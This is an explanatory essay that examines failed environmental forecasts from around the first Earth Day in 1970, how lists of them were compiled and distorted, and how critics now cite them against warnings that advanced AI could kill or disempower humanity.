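# Failed Earth Day 1970 predictions as an argument against warnings of AI catastrophe

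## What was predicted around the first Earth Day, and who compiled the list?

Around 1970, a number of well-credentialed scientists wrongly forecast famine, exhausted resources and choking air pollution within decades. Some people argue that we should therefore discount the experts who now warn of AI catastrophe. AI catastrophe here means that advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control from it, with human extinction as the extreme case. People who make this argument often take their examples of failed forecasts from a single list of 18 items, which the economist Mark Perry of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, made into an annual post.

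Earth Day began in September 1969, when Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, proposed a national "teach-in" on the environment. Some 20 million Americans took part on 22 April 1970. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine Reason, wrote in *Earth Day, Then and Now* (2000) that New York closed Fifth Avenue to cars, more than 2,000 colleges and universities held rallies, and Congress went into recess. People had good reason to protest. The Cuyahoga River in Ohio had caught fire the year before, and an oil well had blown out off Santa Barbara. In Los Angeles, according to Time's *Fighting to Save the Earth from Man* (February 1970), schools stopped children from exercising almost every other day because of smog.

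Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, was the best known of the forecasters. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the book became a best-seller after Ehrlich appeared on Johnny Carson's "Tonight Show" in February 1970, and Carson had him back just before Earth Day. Not every scientist shared his outlook. Newsweek, in *The Ravaged Environment* (1970), attributed the direst view to "a few scientists" and also mentioned "less doleful prophets."

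### The forecasts

Famine was the main subject. Ehrlich told Mademoiselle in April 1970 that within the coming decade starvation would be killing at least 100 to 200 million people a year. Denis Hayes, the chief organiser of Earth Day, wrote in the spring issue of The Living Wilderness that it was "already too late to avoid mass starvation". In the same issue Peter Gunter, a professor at North Texas State University, wrote that demographers agreed almost unanimously that famine would begin in India by 1975 and reach China, the Near East and Africa by 1990. By 2000, on this timetable, only Western Europe, North America and Australia would escape it.

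Life magazine reported in January 1970 that city dwellers would need gas masks within a decade and that air pollution would halve the sunlight reaching the earth by 1985. Kenneth Watt, an ecologist at the University of California, Davis, told Time that nitrogen building up in the atmosphere would in time filter out the light and leave land unusable.

Watt also forecast that the world would have no crude oil left by 2000 "if present trends continue". Harrison Brown of the National Academy of Sciences published a chart of metal reserves in the September 1970 Scientific American. He estimated that lead, zinc, tin, gold and silver would run out before 1990, and copper shortly after 2000.

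Nelson wrote in Look that S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, believed 75 to 80 percent of living animal species would be extinct in 25 years. At Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania on 19 April 1970, Watt said the world had been cooling for about twenty years. If that continued, he said, it would be about four degrees colder in 1990 and eleven degrees colder in 2000, roughly twice the cooling needed for an ice age. Scientists openly disagreed about this at the time, and Newsweek had described a warming theory and a cooling theory side by side that January.

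George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, made the broadest forecast. He told an audience at the University of Rhode Island that civilisation would end within 15 or 30 years unless people acted immediately (Mann, 2020, *Globally, humans are better off today than on the first Earth Day*). Wald seems to have had more than pollution in mind, since the headline of Crea's article on another of his lectures, *Nuclear war, population threaten man's existence*, lists nuclear war first.

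### From Bailey to Perry

Bailey collected these statements for Earth Day's thirtieth anniversary, usually naming the speaker and the outlet and often giving the date. He concluded that the prophets of doom were "not simply wrong, but spectacularly wrong", and he thought the environmentalists of 2000 were making the same mistake.

By the forty-fifth anniversary, Perry was asking Bailey's question again, in Perry (2015). The Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market group, reprinted his 2018 version as *18 Spectacularly Wrong Predictions* (2018), with every item in Perry's wording. All the items also appear in Bailey's article, and Perry's list gives many of them in Bailey's own sentences. By 2018 Perry was calling the list his annual Earth Day post, and he still called it that in Perry (2022).

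He aimed the list at warnings about climate change, and it contains nothing about AI. After the eighteenth item, he told readers to keep the list in mind when they saw claims like those on the Earth Day website, and he quoted a passage from the site on rising seas, record heat and shrinking ice sheets.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, published a separate collection in September 2019, during Climate Week in New York. Myron Ebell and Steven Milloy compiled it from press cuttings that start in 1967, and the Washington Times (2019) printed a selection. To explain its purpose, Ebell asked in *Environmental apocalypse predictions have failed for half a century* whether, after 50 years of mistaken predictions, there is reason to believe the current ones about global warming. Perry's 18 items also kept circulating, and appeared again in Eagle Forum's *Apocalypse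 Not Yet* (2025). When Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93, Lasee (2026) again used his record to argue against climate warnings in *Paul Ehrlich's Failed Doomsday Predictions Expose the Media's Climate Alarmism Double Standard*.

### Sorting the 18 items

Perry calls all 18 items "predictions", but they are different kinds of statements, and what a failure proves depends on the kind. A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if a stated condition holds, such as "if present trends continue". If the condition lapses, events have not tested the claim. A scenario is an invented course of events written to illustrate a danger, not to predict literally what will happen. Other items on the list are flat forecasts with a date, warnings without one, or reports of other people's estimates.

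| Kind of statement | Count | Items on Perry's list |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | 4 | Ehrlich on famine deaths; Ehrlich on deaths from air pollution; Brown on metals; Paul and Anne Ehrlich on rainforest species |
| Conditional forecast | 4 | Wald on the end of civilisation; Watt on nitrogen, on oil and on cooling |
| Scenario | 2 | Ehrlich's "Great Die-Off"; Ehrlich on life expectancy |
| Undated warning | 3 | The biologist Barry Commoner on the survival of the nation; a New York Times editorial on "possible extinction"; Hayes on starvation |
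| Second-hand report | 5 | Ehrlich on when "some experts" expected famine; Gunter's timetable; Life on gas masks and sunlight; Commoner on oxygen in rivers; Nelson quoting Ripley |

Some of these classifications are judgement calls. Perry's item on air pollution combines a forecast from the Mademoiselle interview, that dirty air would "certainly" take hundreds of thousands of lives in the next few years, with a scenario in which smog kills 200,000 Americans in 1973. The item on life expectancy combines a hedged remark in Audubon, that DDT and related chemicals "may have" shortened lives, with figures from the same scenario. The table classifies each item by the part that makes a definite claim. A reader could fairly move Gunter and Life up into the dated forecasts, since both presented the claims of the experts they cited without reservation.

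The rainforest item doesn't belong to Earth Day at all. The Ehrlichs wrote it in 1975, as Perry's own entry acknowledges.

### What happened to the wording

The smog deaths and the life-expectancy figures come from "Eco-Catastrophe!", which Ehrlich published in the magazine *Ramparts* in September 1969. Bailey placed it in a special Earth Day issue, and Perry corrected the year. SF Encyclopedia's *Ehrlich, Paul R* describes its predictions as "fictionalized", and Author Wars' *Eco-Catastrophe!* lists it as short fiction, reprinted in the anthology *Best SF: 1969*. In the piece, Ehrlich imagined a government study, published in 1973, which found that Americans born since 1946 could expect to live only 49 years and that the figure might fall to 42 by 1980.

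Bailey reported this accurately in 2000, saying that Ehrlich was "envisioning" such a study. Perry left out the study and wrote that Ehrlich "warned" of a life expectancy of 49 years. Range's *Happy Birthday Earth Day* (2020) describes Ehrlich as "stating" it as a fact about mankind. Ridley's Atlantic essay *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong* (2026) says he warned that the average American's life expectancy would fall to 42 by 1980, and notes that Ehrlich outlived the prediction by half a century.

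In Reason's *Earth Day Turns 50* (2020), Bailey returned to Ehrlich's essay and wrote that it "was not a prediction for how the 1970s would literally unfold". He added, reasonably, that Ehrlich meant it to frighten people and closed it with "an actual prediction" that most of the people who would die in the greatest cataclysm in history had already been born.

Commoner cited a National Research Council estimate that by 1980 the oxygen demand of municipal waste would equal all the oxygen in the summer flow of US rivers. Bailey quoted the estimate and named the council, then added a "translation" in which the waste uses up the oxygen and the fish suffocate. Perry omitted both the estimate and the council and presented Bailey's translation as something Commoner "predicted".

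Bailey wrote that Ehrlich, in a "Great Die-Off" scenario for The Progressive, was "assuring readers" that about 4 billion people, including 65 million Americans, would die between 1980 and 1989, and Perry copied the sentence. For years people repeated the numbers without having seen the article. Ed Darrell, a blogger who suspected that someone had made them up, asked for the source in *Pure political smear from Walter Williams* (2011), and a reader named Alex Cull eventually found a 1970 paperback reprint.

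The piece, "Looking Backward from 2000 A.D.," is written as a confidential report to the President, dated 1 January 2000, from an invented Secretary of Population and the Environment. In the report, famine kills 65 million Americans during the 1980s, a strain of Marburg virus kills 125 million, and 22.6 million people are left in the country. The toll of nearly four billion is for the whole world over fifteen years, so the period Bailey gave for it was also too short. Cull thought the piece read like a very short science fiction story and said he would call it a scenario if forced to choose. A New York Times retrospective, whose text the Pulitzer Center carries, nevertheless says Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, including 65 million Americans, whose deaths the piece had placed in the 1980s.

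Other copies of the list contain smaller errors. The Washington Policy Center wrote in *Earth Day 2008* (2008) that the New York Times "foresaw" human extinction, but the editorial had urged people to stop pollution to avert a "possible" extinction. In *Here's How Wrong Past Environmental Predictions Have Been*, Williams (2017) attributed the Mademoiselle quotation to The Progressive. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's headline for a 1969 remark by Ehrlich said that everyone would disappear in a cloud of blue steam by 1989, but left out the words "unless we're extremely lucky", which are in the full sentence printed by The Daily Signal.

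Bailey and Perry quoted Watt's nitrogen forecast accurately but left out its context. Watt was describing what would happen "at the present rate", and Time added in its next sentence that tougher car-emission standards in California would start to reduce the problem the following year. Some of the omitted text also counts against Watt, who argued a line later that California's air might start a wave of mass deaths by 1975, perhaps beginning in Long Beach. Neither Bailey nor Perry used that forecast, though it is more specific than the one they chose.

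### What is left

Three of Perry's items remain clear failed forecasts that the speakers made in their own voice: Ehrlich's 100 to 200 million people starving each year, Brown's dates for the metals, and the Ehrlichs' forecast for the rainforests. Gunter's timetable, Life's gas masks and dimmed sunlight, and Ripley's extinctions failed just as clearly, but they were relayed secondhand. A generous count would include them, for a total of six.

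Ehrlich's remaining dated forecast, on deaths from air pollution, is harder to judge. Bailey answered it with figures showing that American air got cleaner, but those figures don't measure deaths. John Maddox, the science editor whom Bailey presents as having been right about the future, believed that halving US air pollution would add three to five years to life expectancy. If Maddox was roughly right, air pollution was already killing a great many people.

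Ehrlich sometimes hedged, but that does not make him a cautious forecaster whom his critics have misquoted. The day after Earth Day he told Playboy that air pollution "could very easily" bring mass starvation to the United States within two decades, and that he thought there was still time to turn things around. Yet in another interview for Earth Day, which Mann quotes, he said the planet had two years before further efforts would be futile. He introduced the scenarios in *The Population Bomb* by saying that none would "come true as stated", but he also said, in the passage Gizmodo excerpts, that they showed the kinds of disasters that "will occur". James Hanley, arguing with Darrell under the same blog post, put the objection well when he said that the scenarios were about how the disaster would unfold, and that Ehrlich treated the disaster itself as settled.

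Hanley quoted directly from the prologue of *The Population Bomb*, where Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich gave a date and a number, and he left no room to argue that the forecast failed because somebody acted in time. It is the clearest failure among these predictions, but it isn't on Perry's list of 18.

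## What happened instead, and why were the forecasts wrong?

### Food and population

Famines killed a little over 3 million people in the 1970s. That is the sum of the decade's entries in the World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* (2025), a table of famines since 1870 that each killed an estimated 100,000 people or more. The total leaves out the Biafran famine in Nigeria, which killed 1.3 million people from 1968 to 1970. The entries for the 1980s add up to about 1.6 million. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich had forecast hundreds of millions of deaths for the 1970s, and in *Mademoiselle* he had forecast at least 100 million a year.

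The Mademoiselle figure was far outside anything in the historical record. Famines killed about 130 million people from 1870 to 1970, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. Ehrlich expected starvation to kill most of that number every year. Bailey's obituary of Ehrlich in Reason, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died*, puts the death rate in 1968 at about 12 per 1,000 people. In a population of 3.5 billion, that is about 42 million deaths a year from all causes, and starvation alone would have had to kill more than twice that many. Instead, the death rate fell to 8 per 1,000 by 2023.

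The famines that did happen rarely fit Ehrlich's explanation that population would outrun the food supply. The Khmer Rouge starved about 1.2 million Cambodians through collectivisation and deliberate deprivation. In Bangladesh, where 1.5 million died in 1974, floods followed a civil war and the United States cut off food aid. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) cites research showing that food available per person in Bangladesh did not fall significantly. Prices soared because people expected a shortage and bought in a panic. The World Peace Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* sorts 68 famines since 1870 by trigger. Armed conflict set off 36 of them, and bad weather or other natural causes set off 16.

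Gunter's timetable had famine starting in India by 1975, but the foundation's table lists no famine there after the Bengal famine of the 1940s. The closest event to the predicted famine was a drought in the state of Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973, and researchers still disagree about whether it raised the death rate.

Famine still killed more than a million people between 2020 and 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. But the World Peace Foundation's *War Famines* attributes all the recent famines to war, genocide or both.

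Population itself came much closer to the forecasts. Ehrlich and Gunter expected between 7 and 7.2 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. In Reason in 2000, Bailey called this "nearly 30 percent fewer than predicted", but the shortfall is about 15 percent. The forecasters missed how quickly families were shrinking. Women had 4.8 children on average in 1970 and 2.4 by 2020. Maddox, the science editor, anticipated the decline, arguing in 1972 that poor countries would follow the path rich ones had already taken, in which death rates fall first and birth rates later.

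Still, the world's population grew by 2.4 billion in thirty years, and those extra people ate better than their parents had, so slower population growth can't be the main reason the famine forecasts failed. The larger error was underestimating food production. From the 1960s on, high-yield crops, fertiliser and irrigation spread through poor countries. This Green Revolution raised harvests faster than the population grew. Bailey reported in Reason in 2020 that world food production had more than tripled since 1970, and that the daily supply had risen from around 2,400 calories per person to nearly 3,000.

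This was partly foreseeable, although Ehrlich's defenders sometimes say that nobody could have foreseen it. Yields in developing countries had nearly doubled between 1965 and 1970. Maddox pointed out that during the 1960s food production had grown by 2.7 percent a year and population by 2 percent, and that in India and Southeast Asia food production was growing by 4 percent. Ehrlich knew about the new crops but predicted that the Green Revolution was "going to turn brown".

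Norman Borlaug, the agricultural scientist who led much of the effort, also doubted that the gains would last. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) recounts that he used his 1970 Nobel lecture to call them a temporary reprieve and to urge population control as well. The forecasters were also writing within a decade of China's Great Leap Forward, when government policy caused a famine that killed 30 million people or more. It was reasonable in 1970 to worry about hunger, but not to say that nothing could prevent mass starvation, because food production was already growing faster than population.

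### Metals and oil

None of the metals ran out by the dates Brown predicted. Bailey's 2020 article in Reason gives world reserves for two later years, which can be compared with Brown's forecasts.

| Metal | Brown's date for exhaustion | Reserves in 1974 (tons) | Reserves in 2019 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Shortly after 2000 | 417 million | 830 million |
| Lead | Before 1990 | 132 million | 83 million |
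| Zinc | Before 1990 | 236 million | 230 million |
| Tin | Before 1990 | 10 million | 4.7 million |
| Gold | Before 1990 | 41,000 | 54,000 |
| Silver | Before 1990 | 187,000 | 560,000 |

Reserves of copper, gold and silver grew despite 45 years of mining. This is possible because reserves include only the metal that companies have located and can extract at a profit with current prices and methods. When a metal gets scarce, its price rises, so poorer ore becomes worth mining, companies explore more, and manufacturers use less of the metal or switch to something else.

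Brown knew some of this and said his estimates allowed for discovery and innovation, but they allowed for far too little. Anyone who uses current reserves to predict when a metal will run out will make the same mistake in any decade. In 2000, the US Geological Survey put silver reserves at 26 years of mining at the rates of the time, which by this reasoning would have meant no silver after 2026.

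Watt's oil forecast depended on consumption growing rapidly for decades. Maddox cited a 1970 estimate that about 2.1 trillion barrels remained, enough for well over a century at the 15 billion barrels a year the world was then using. To use it all by 2000, the world would have had to increase its consumption by about 9 percent every year for thirty years. Watt did say "if present trends continue", but growth like that tends to stop because buyers cut back as oil becomes scarce and expensive. The estimate Maddox cited was also too low. By 2014 the US Energy Information Administration put technically recoverable oil at about 3.4 trillion barrels.

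### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that scarcity would raise the price of raw materials. Simon, who believed that human ingenuity would keep those prices from rising in the long run, let Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and ten years from 29 September. The two men bought $200 worth of each metal on paper. Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference if the metals cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay Simon if they cost less.

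All five metals got cheaper. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent, copper by around 20 percent, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Ehrlich's cheque makes the fall in metal prices look bigger than it was. Bailey wrote in an obituary in Reason that the basket lost more than half its price, but *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) puts the real fall at 36 percent. The smaller figure fits the price changes of the individual metals, and inflation seems to explain the difference. Consumer prices rose by nearly 60 percent over the decade, so a basket that kept pace with inflation would have cost nearly $1,600 in 1990. A 36 percent fall from that price is close to the amount Ehrlich paid.

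Simon was also lucky that the bet covered the 1980s. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) reran the bet for all 99 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of them. The 1980s were among Ehrlich's fifteen worst periods. Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019, left out war years, and found that Simon would have won 69.9 percent of the time. Neither percentage deserves much weight, because the periods overlap so heavily that a century of prices contains only about ten separate tests, and because the result depends on whether war years are included.

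Long-run prices are better evidence, since both men were arguing about the long run. Those prices don't show the sustained rise that would be expected if resources were running out. Hannah Ritchie's analysis for Our World in Data found that real prices for the five metals had changed little since 1900, although the world now mines 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) found that copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, while a broader index of 42 commodities was lower.

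According to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, Ehrlich said the bet "doesn't mean anything" and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich expected metal prices to rise eventually, but said he worried more about the planet's declining capacity to absorb human damage. He declined Simon's offer of a second, larger bet. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a bet on different indicators, which Simon turned down.

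### Temperature and carbon dioxide

Watt made his cooling forecast on the condition that present trends continued, but that doesn't excuse it, because the trend never implied cooling that fast. Four degrees between 1970 and 1990 is 0.2 degrees a year, and the further seven degrees he expected by 2000 would have required 0.7 a year. The world had been cooling since the 1940s, but only by a few tenths of a degree at most, or roughly 0.01 degrees a year. Watt projected cooling at ten times that rate or more until 1990, and even faster cooling after that.

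Watt was also out of step with climate scientists. *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus* (Peterson, Connolley and Fleck, 2008) reviewed research published from 1965 to 1979 and found 7 papers that supported cooling, 44 that predicted warming and 20 that took neither side, according to *Study debunks 'global cooling' concern of '70s* (Rice, 2008). Much of that research appeared after Watt's speech, so the count doesn't show exactly what he could have read. But in 1965 a panel of President Johnson's science advisers had warned that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could cause "measurable and perhaps marked" climate change by 2000. Researchers soon found that the cooling was largely confined to the Northern Hemisphere.

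Some of the Earth Day literature was right to warn about global warming. *The Environmental Handbook*, prepared for the 1970 teach-in, reprinted Ehrlich's scenario of smog disasters and mass famine. It also included an essay by its editor, Garrett De Bell, who wrote that scientists were becoming worried about rising carbon dioxide and the greenhouse effect. He proposed that Americans cut their energy use by a quarter within a decade.

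In 1972, Maddox calculated that carbon dioxide would rise by 15 percent by 2000 and warm the earth's surface by about half a degree Celsius. Both figures turned out roughly right. He thought people could avoid calamity by regulating the gas, at considerable expense.

The warming forecasts were better founded than Watt's forecast of cooling. Charles David Keeling had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air since 1957, and physicists knew how the gas traps heat. Watt relied on a short run of falling temperatures, and scientists were still arguing about its cause.

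In the 2000 article where he first collected the failed predictions, Bailey also played down the carbon dioxide warning, which was coming true. He accepted that the surface had warmed by about one degree Fahrenheit in a century, but he stressed measurements suggesting that the atmosphere "may not have warmed at all since 1979", and said the gap cast serious doubt on the climate models. To his credit, he changed his account as the evidence changed. Twenty years later, also in Reason, he reported that the world had warmed by about 1°C since the first Earth Day and was on track for another 2°C by the end of the century, and he credited both De Bell and Maddox with having worried about it.

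### Did the warnings prevent the disasters?

Defenders of the forecasters often reply that the disasters didn't happen because people acted on the warnings. Some warnings certainly are self-defeating in this way. Steven Novella, in The NESS's *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018), gives the example of the Y2K computer bug, which did little damage after programmers spent years fixing it. Whether the same happened after Earth Day depends on the subject of the forecast.

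The reply is strongest for air pollution. American emissions of six major pollutants fell by 74 percent between 1970 and 2018, while the economy grew by 275 percent. Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren had described environmental damage as population times affluence times technology, where technology means the damage done per unit of output. For these pollutants, the technology term fell by about 93 percent. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben credits the protesters. In *Let's TALK climate* (2026), he writes that people "got loud", that Congress passed the Clean Air Act and other laws within 18 months, and that those laws made the air far cleaner.

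Bailey objected in Reason in 2000 that the air was already getting cleaner by 1970. Particulates fell by 25 percent between 1960 and 1970, and sulphur dioxide by 35 percent between 1962 and 1970. Sulphur dioxide then fell by another 75 percent by the late 1990s. It fell by about 5 percent a year both before and after the Clean Air Act of 1970, which is good evidence that the law did not start the decline.

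It is weaker evidence that regulation didn't matter. Congress had passed an earlier Clean Air Act in 1963, cities had their own smoke rules, and the same pace is usually harder to keep up once industry has made the cheap cuts. Bailey's figures for the 1960s also leave out most of the pollution from car exhausts, which government standards did much to reduce. Bailey himself wrote that 20 new cars emitted as much as one from the 1960s, and that the switch to unleaded petrol had a "huge impact".

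Public alarm probably explains part of why American air is as clean as it is. But Life magazine's forecast that pollution would halve the sunlight by 1985 would have been wrong anyway, because smoke and sulphur were already declining.

The reply that warnings prevented the disaster mostly fails for food. Farmers were planting high-yield crops before Ehrlich published his book in 1968, so the book can't have been the reason. Novella argues more carefully that the Green Revolution was a deliberate effort by people who saw hunger coming, and that they get too little credit because nobody notices a famine that doesn't happen. He is right about that, and earlier warnings may have encouraged the effort. But Ehrlich had ruled out any rescue in advance and dismissed the one that worked, so he can't credit it to his warning. Governments did act on population, some coercively, but fertility fell nearly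 everywhere, and food supply still grew faster than population.

There is little reason to think that warnings prevented shortages of metals. Mining companies and manufacturers were responding to prices, and they would have done so even if Brown had never published his chart.

Bailey complained more broadly that if things go badly the prophets were right, and if things go well they say it was because people heeded them, so "they get to claim that they were right all along". We can test this defence by asking what people changed, when they changed it, and whether the forecaster had said beforehand that the change would help. The defence passes part of this test for the forecasts about American air pollution, but not for Ehrlich's forecast of famine.

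### Ehrlich's defence

Ehrlich never accepted that he had been wrong in any way that mattered. In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) argued that the original book's basic message was "even more important today than it was forty years ago". According to Kovarik, Ehrlich said that year that the book had been "way too optimistic". He and his supporters granted that the Green Revolution might have held off famine, but said that humanity was increasingly damaging the planet, including through climate change and toxic pollution.

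The argument started up again when Paul Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026. Bailey's obituary called him a false prophet who was "never right but never in doubt". Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) credited him with helping to found the study of co-evolution, the way species such as caterpillars and their food plants shape one another, and noted that he had won the Crafoord Prize, which covers fields that the Nobel prizes don't. His research was mostly on butterflies, birds and plants, but the forecasts that failed worst were about farming and commodity markets, where he had no comparable record.

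Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich co-founded, conceded that his famine forecast was wrong but conceded little else. Nater (2026), in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, wrote on the group's site that the death toll was "nowhere near" what Ehrlich had predicted. In Nater's account, Ehrlich's mistake was to think that overpopulation would cost people their lives within a decade, when the damage was instead to nature, through deforestation, lost species and a changing climate. A Washington Post editorial had accused Ehrlich of distracting people from real problems such as climate change, pollution and war, and Nater attacked it because Ehrlich had written about all of them.

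Nater is right that he had, and modern farming has done a lot of environmental damage. But this defence replaces a claim that had a number and a date with one that has neither. Novella had already argued in 2018 that if Ehrlich's point is only that the earth has finite resources, it is obviously true but adds no insight, and that the parts Ehrlich did add were wrong.

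## How are the failed predictions used against warnings about AI?

### The texts

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The post had more than 150 million views two days later (Fortune, 2026).

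The American opinion site Issues & Insights replied on 11 September with *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). It opens by quoting Coxon on AI, Greta Thunberg on climate change, and Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve. The editors wrote that they would worry about AI if they hadn't already heard "countless predictions" of this kind from experts. The opening quotes Coxon as saying that AI "can kill us all by the end of the decade", but Coxon wrote "could" and was describing what AI developers believe. The editorial quotes the full sentence later, but its opening version is blunter than the original, as are many retellings of Ehrlich's scenarios.

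Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares Ehrlich with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who argues that a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. The essay opens with the sentence "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", then identifies the speaker as Ehrlich. He said it on television in 1970, and by "the end" he meant that the planet would lose its capacity to sustain humanity (Defant, *A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism*, 2026). The essay also quotes the closing prediction of "Eco-Catastrophe!", so both of its main quotations date from within a year of the first Earth Day.

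Two other critics of AI warnings use the history of failed forecasts without quoting any from Earth Day. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wrote in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that fear of AI is only the newest of many panics, all of them mistaken. He mentions the "population bomb" and peak oil but does not name Ehrlich. The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, cites only forecasts of war, including Hans Morgenthau's 1979 statement that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war.

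Perry's list of 18 doesn't seem to have contributed much to the argument against AI warnings. Ehrlich's famine figure is on it, but people have repeated that figure for decades, so the Issues & Insights editors could have found it in many other places. American Thinker's *The answer is not blowing in the wind* (2025) reprinted the list, but in an argument about climate change. The Issues & Insights editors had already used the "Doomsday Cult" label against climate warnings in *The Doomsday Cult And Its Many, Many Failed Predictions* (2023), and have since extended that argument to AI.

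Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies the history of industry, gives the most developed version in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). He finds the same cycle in fears of overpopulation, resource exhaustion, nuclear winter and now AI. Intellectuals start with something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some then loosen their assumptions and describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two. Activists and journalists spread the story without the caveats, and after twenty or thirty years the public loses interest. Landau-Taylor thinks people should therefore demand a complete argument before they believe the next warning. But he also says they should judge each forecast on its technical merits, which Lewis and the Issues & Insights editors don't attempt.

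### Four arguments

The critics make four arguments, all of which appear in the Pessimists Archive essay. They argue that past forecasts of doom failed, so the warnings about AI probably will too; that the same kind of person makes both; that the forecasters never accept that events have refuted them; and that acting on a false alarm does harm.

The first argument is the one that the Earth Day record is supposed to support most directly. In premises, it runs like this:

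1. For at least fifty years, prominent people have forecast that some modern trend or technology would bring catastrophe within a few decades.
2. The dates passed and the catastrophes didn't happen.
3. Warnings of AI catastrophe are forecasts of the same kind.
4. So AI catastrophe probably won't happen either.

The strength of this argument depends mainly on the third premise, and on whether people have counted the warnings that came true as carefully as those that failed. The Pessimists Archive writer also makes technical objections to Yudkowsky that don't depend on Ehrlich's forecasts. One is that chess, where computers easily beat people, is a bounded game and a poor model of the real world.

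### The forecasters

The Pessimists Archive writer calls Ehrlich and Yudkowsky "fearmongers" who associate with academics and claim to be rational. The comparison is odd because the two men's credentials are so different. Ehrlich held a named chair at Stanford, and his prizes included a MacArthur "genius" grant, as Washington Free Beacon's *Insect-ifying Humanity* recounts. Yudkowsky has no such credentials, and the Pessimists Archive writer introduces him as self-taught.

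Many of the people who now warn about AI build the systems themselves and are not celebrity professors or outsiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Those who signed don't necessarily share Hubinger's estimate, but the letter shows that concern about the speed of the work is common among the people doing it.

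That weakens the comparison with Ehrlich, who was a biologist making forecasts about farming, but it doesn't remove it. Harrison Brown was a geochemist, so metals were much closer to his field, and his dates were still badly wrong. Wald had a Nobel Prize. When critics attacked Ehrlich in 2022, he replied that if he was always wrong "so is science", since his work was peer-reviewed and he had won nearly every scientific honour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*. The 1970 predictions are a good reason not to accept a forecast because of who made it.

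The insiders' area of expertise also matters. Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's forecast but defends him against people who called him an entry-level employee or a political operative. Marcus thinks Coxon is well placed to report what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic believe, but that some of his other claims fall outside his expertise. This seems right. Someone who trains models knows a lot about how fast they are improving and how reliably their makers can control them. But whether a hostile AI could kill eight billion people also depends on biology, weapons and how governments would respond, and training models teaches little about those.

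Other critics treat industry experience as a reason for distrust. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. Michael Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help sell AI. AI companies need investors to believe that they are selling the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end civilisation would seem capable of routine work such as answering emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings at the time.

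Serazio says the risk can be real even if the warning is good advertising. A motive gives listeners a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show whether the claim is false. A promotional motive is also harder to see in Coxon, who resigned and accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly, though Serazio would reply that the accusations work as promotion whether or not Coxon meant them to. Companies that profit from general alarm about AI may also lose money if the alarm leads to regulation.

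Together, these complaints disqualify almost everyone who could give a warning. The critics reject Yudkowsky because he is an outsider and Coxon because he was an insider, and Ehrlich's example seems to rule out distinguished academics. An argument that would dismiss every messenger can't help anyone tell true warnings from false ones.

### Accepting refutation

Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* and once shared Ehrlich's fears, asked "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you decide that "maybe it didn't end because that reason was wrong?" He was speaking to the documentary series Retro Report, according to Catholic Counselors' *Better late than never, I suppose…*. The interviewers put the question to Ehrlich, who answered that timing "to an ecologist" is very different from timing to an average person, according to the blog Practical Eschatology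 (2015). Defant writes that in the same year Ehrlich said his language would be "even more apocalyptic" if he wrote the book again.

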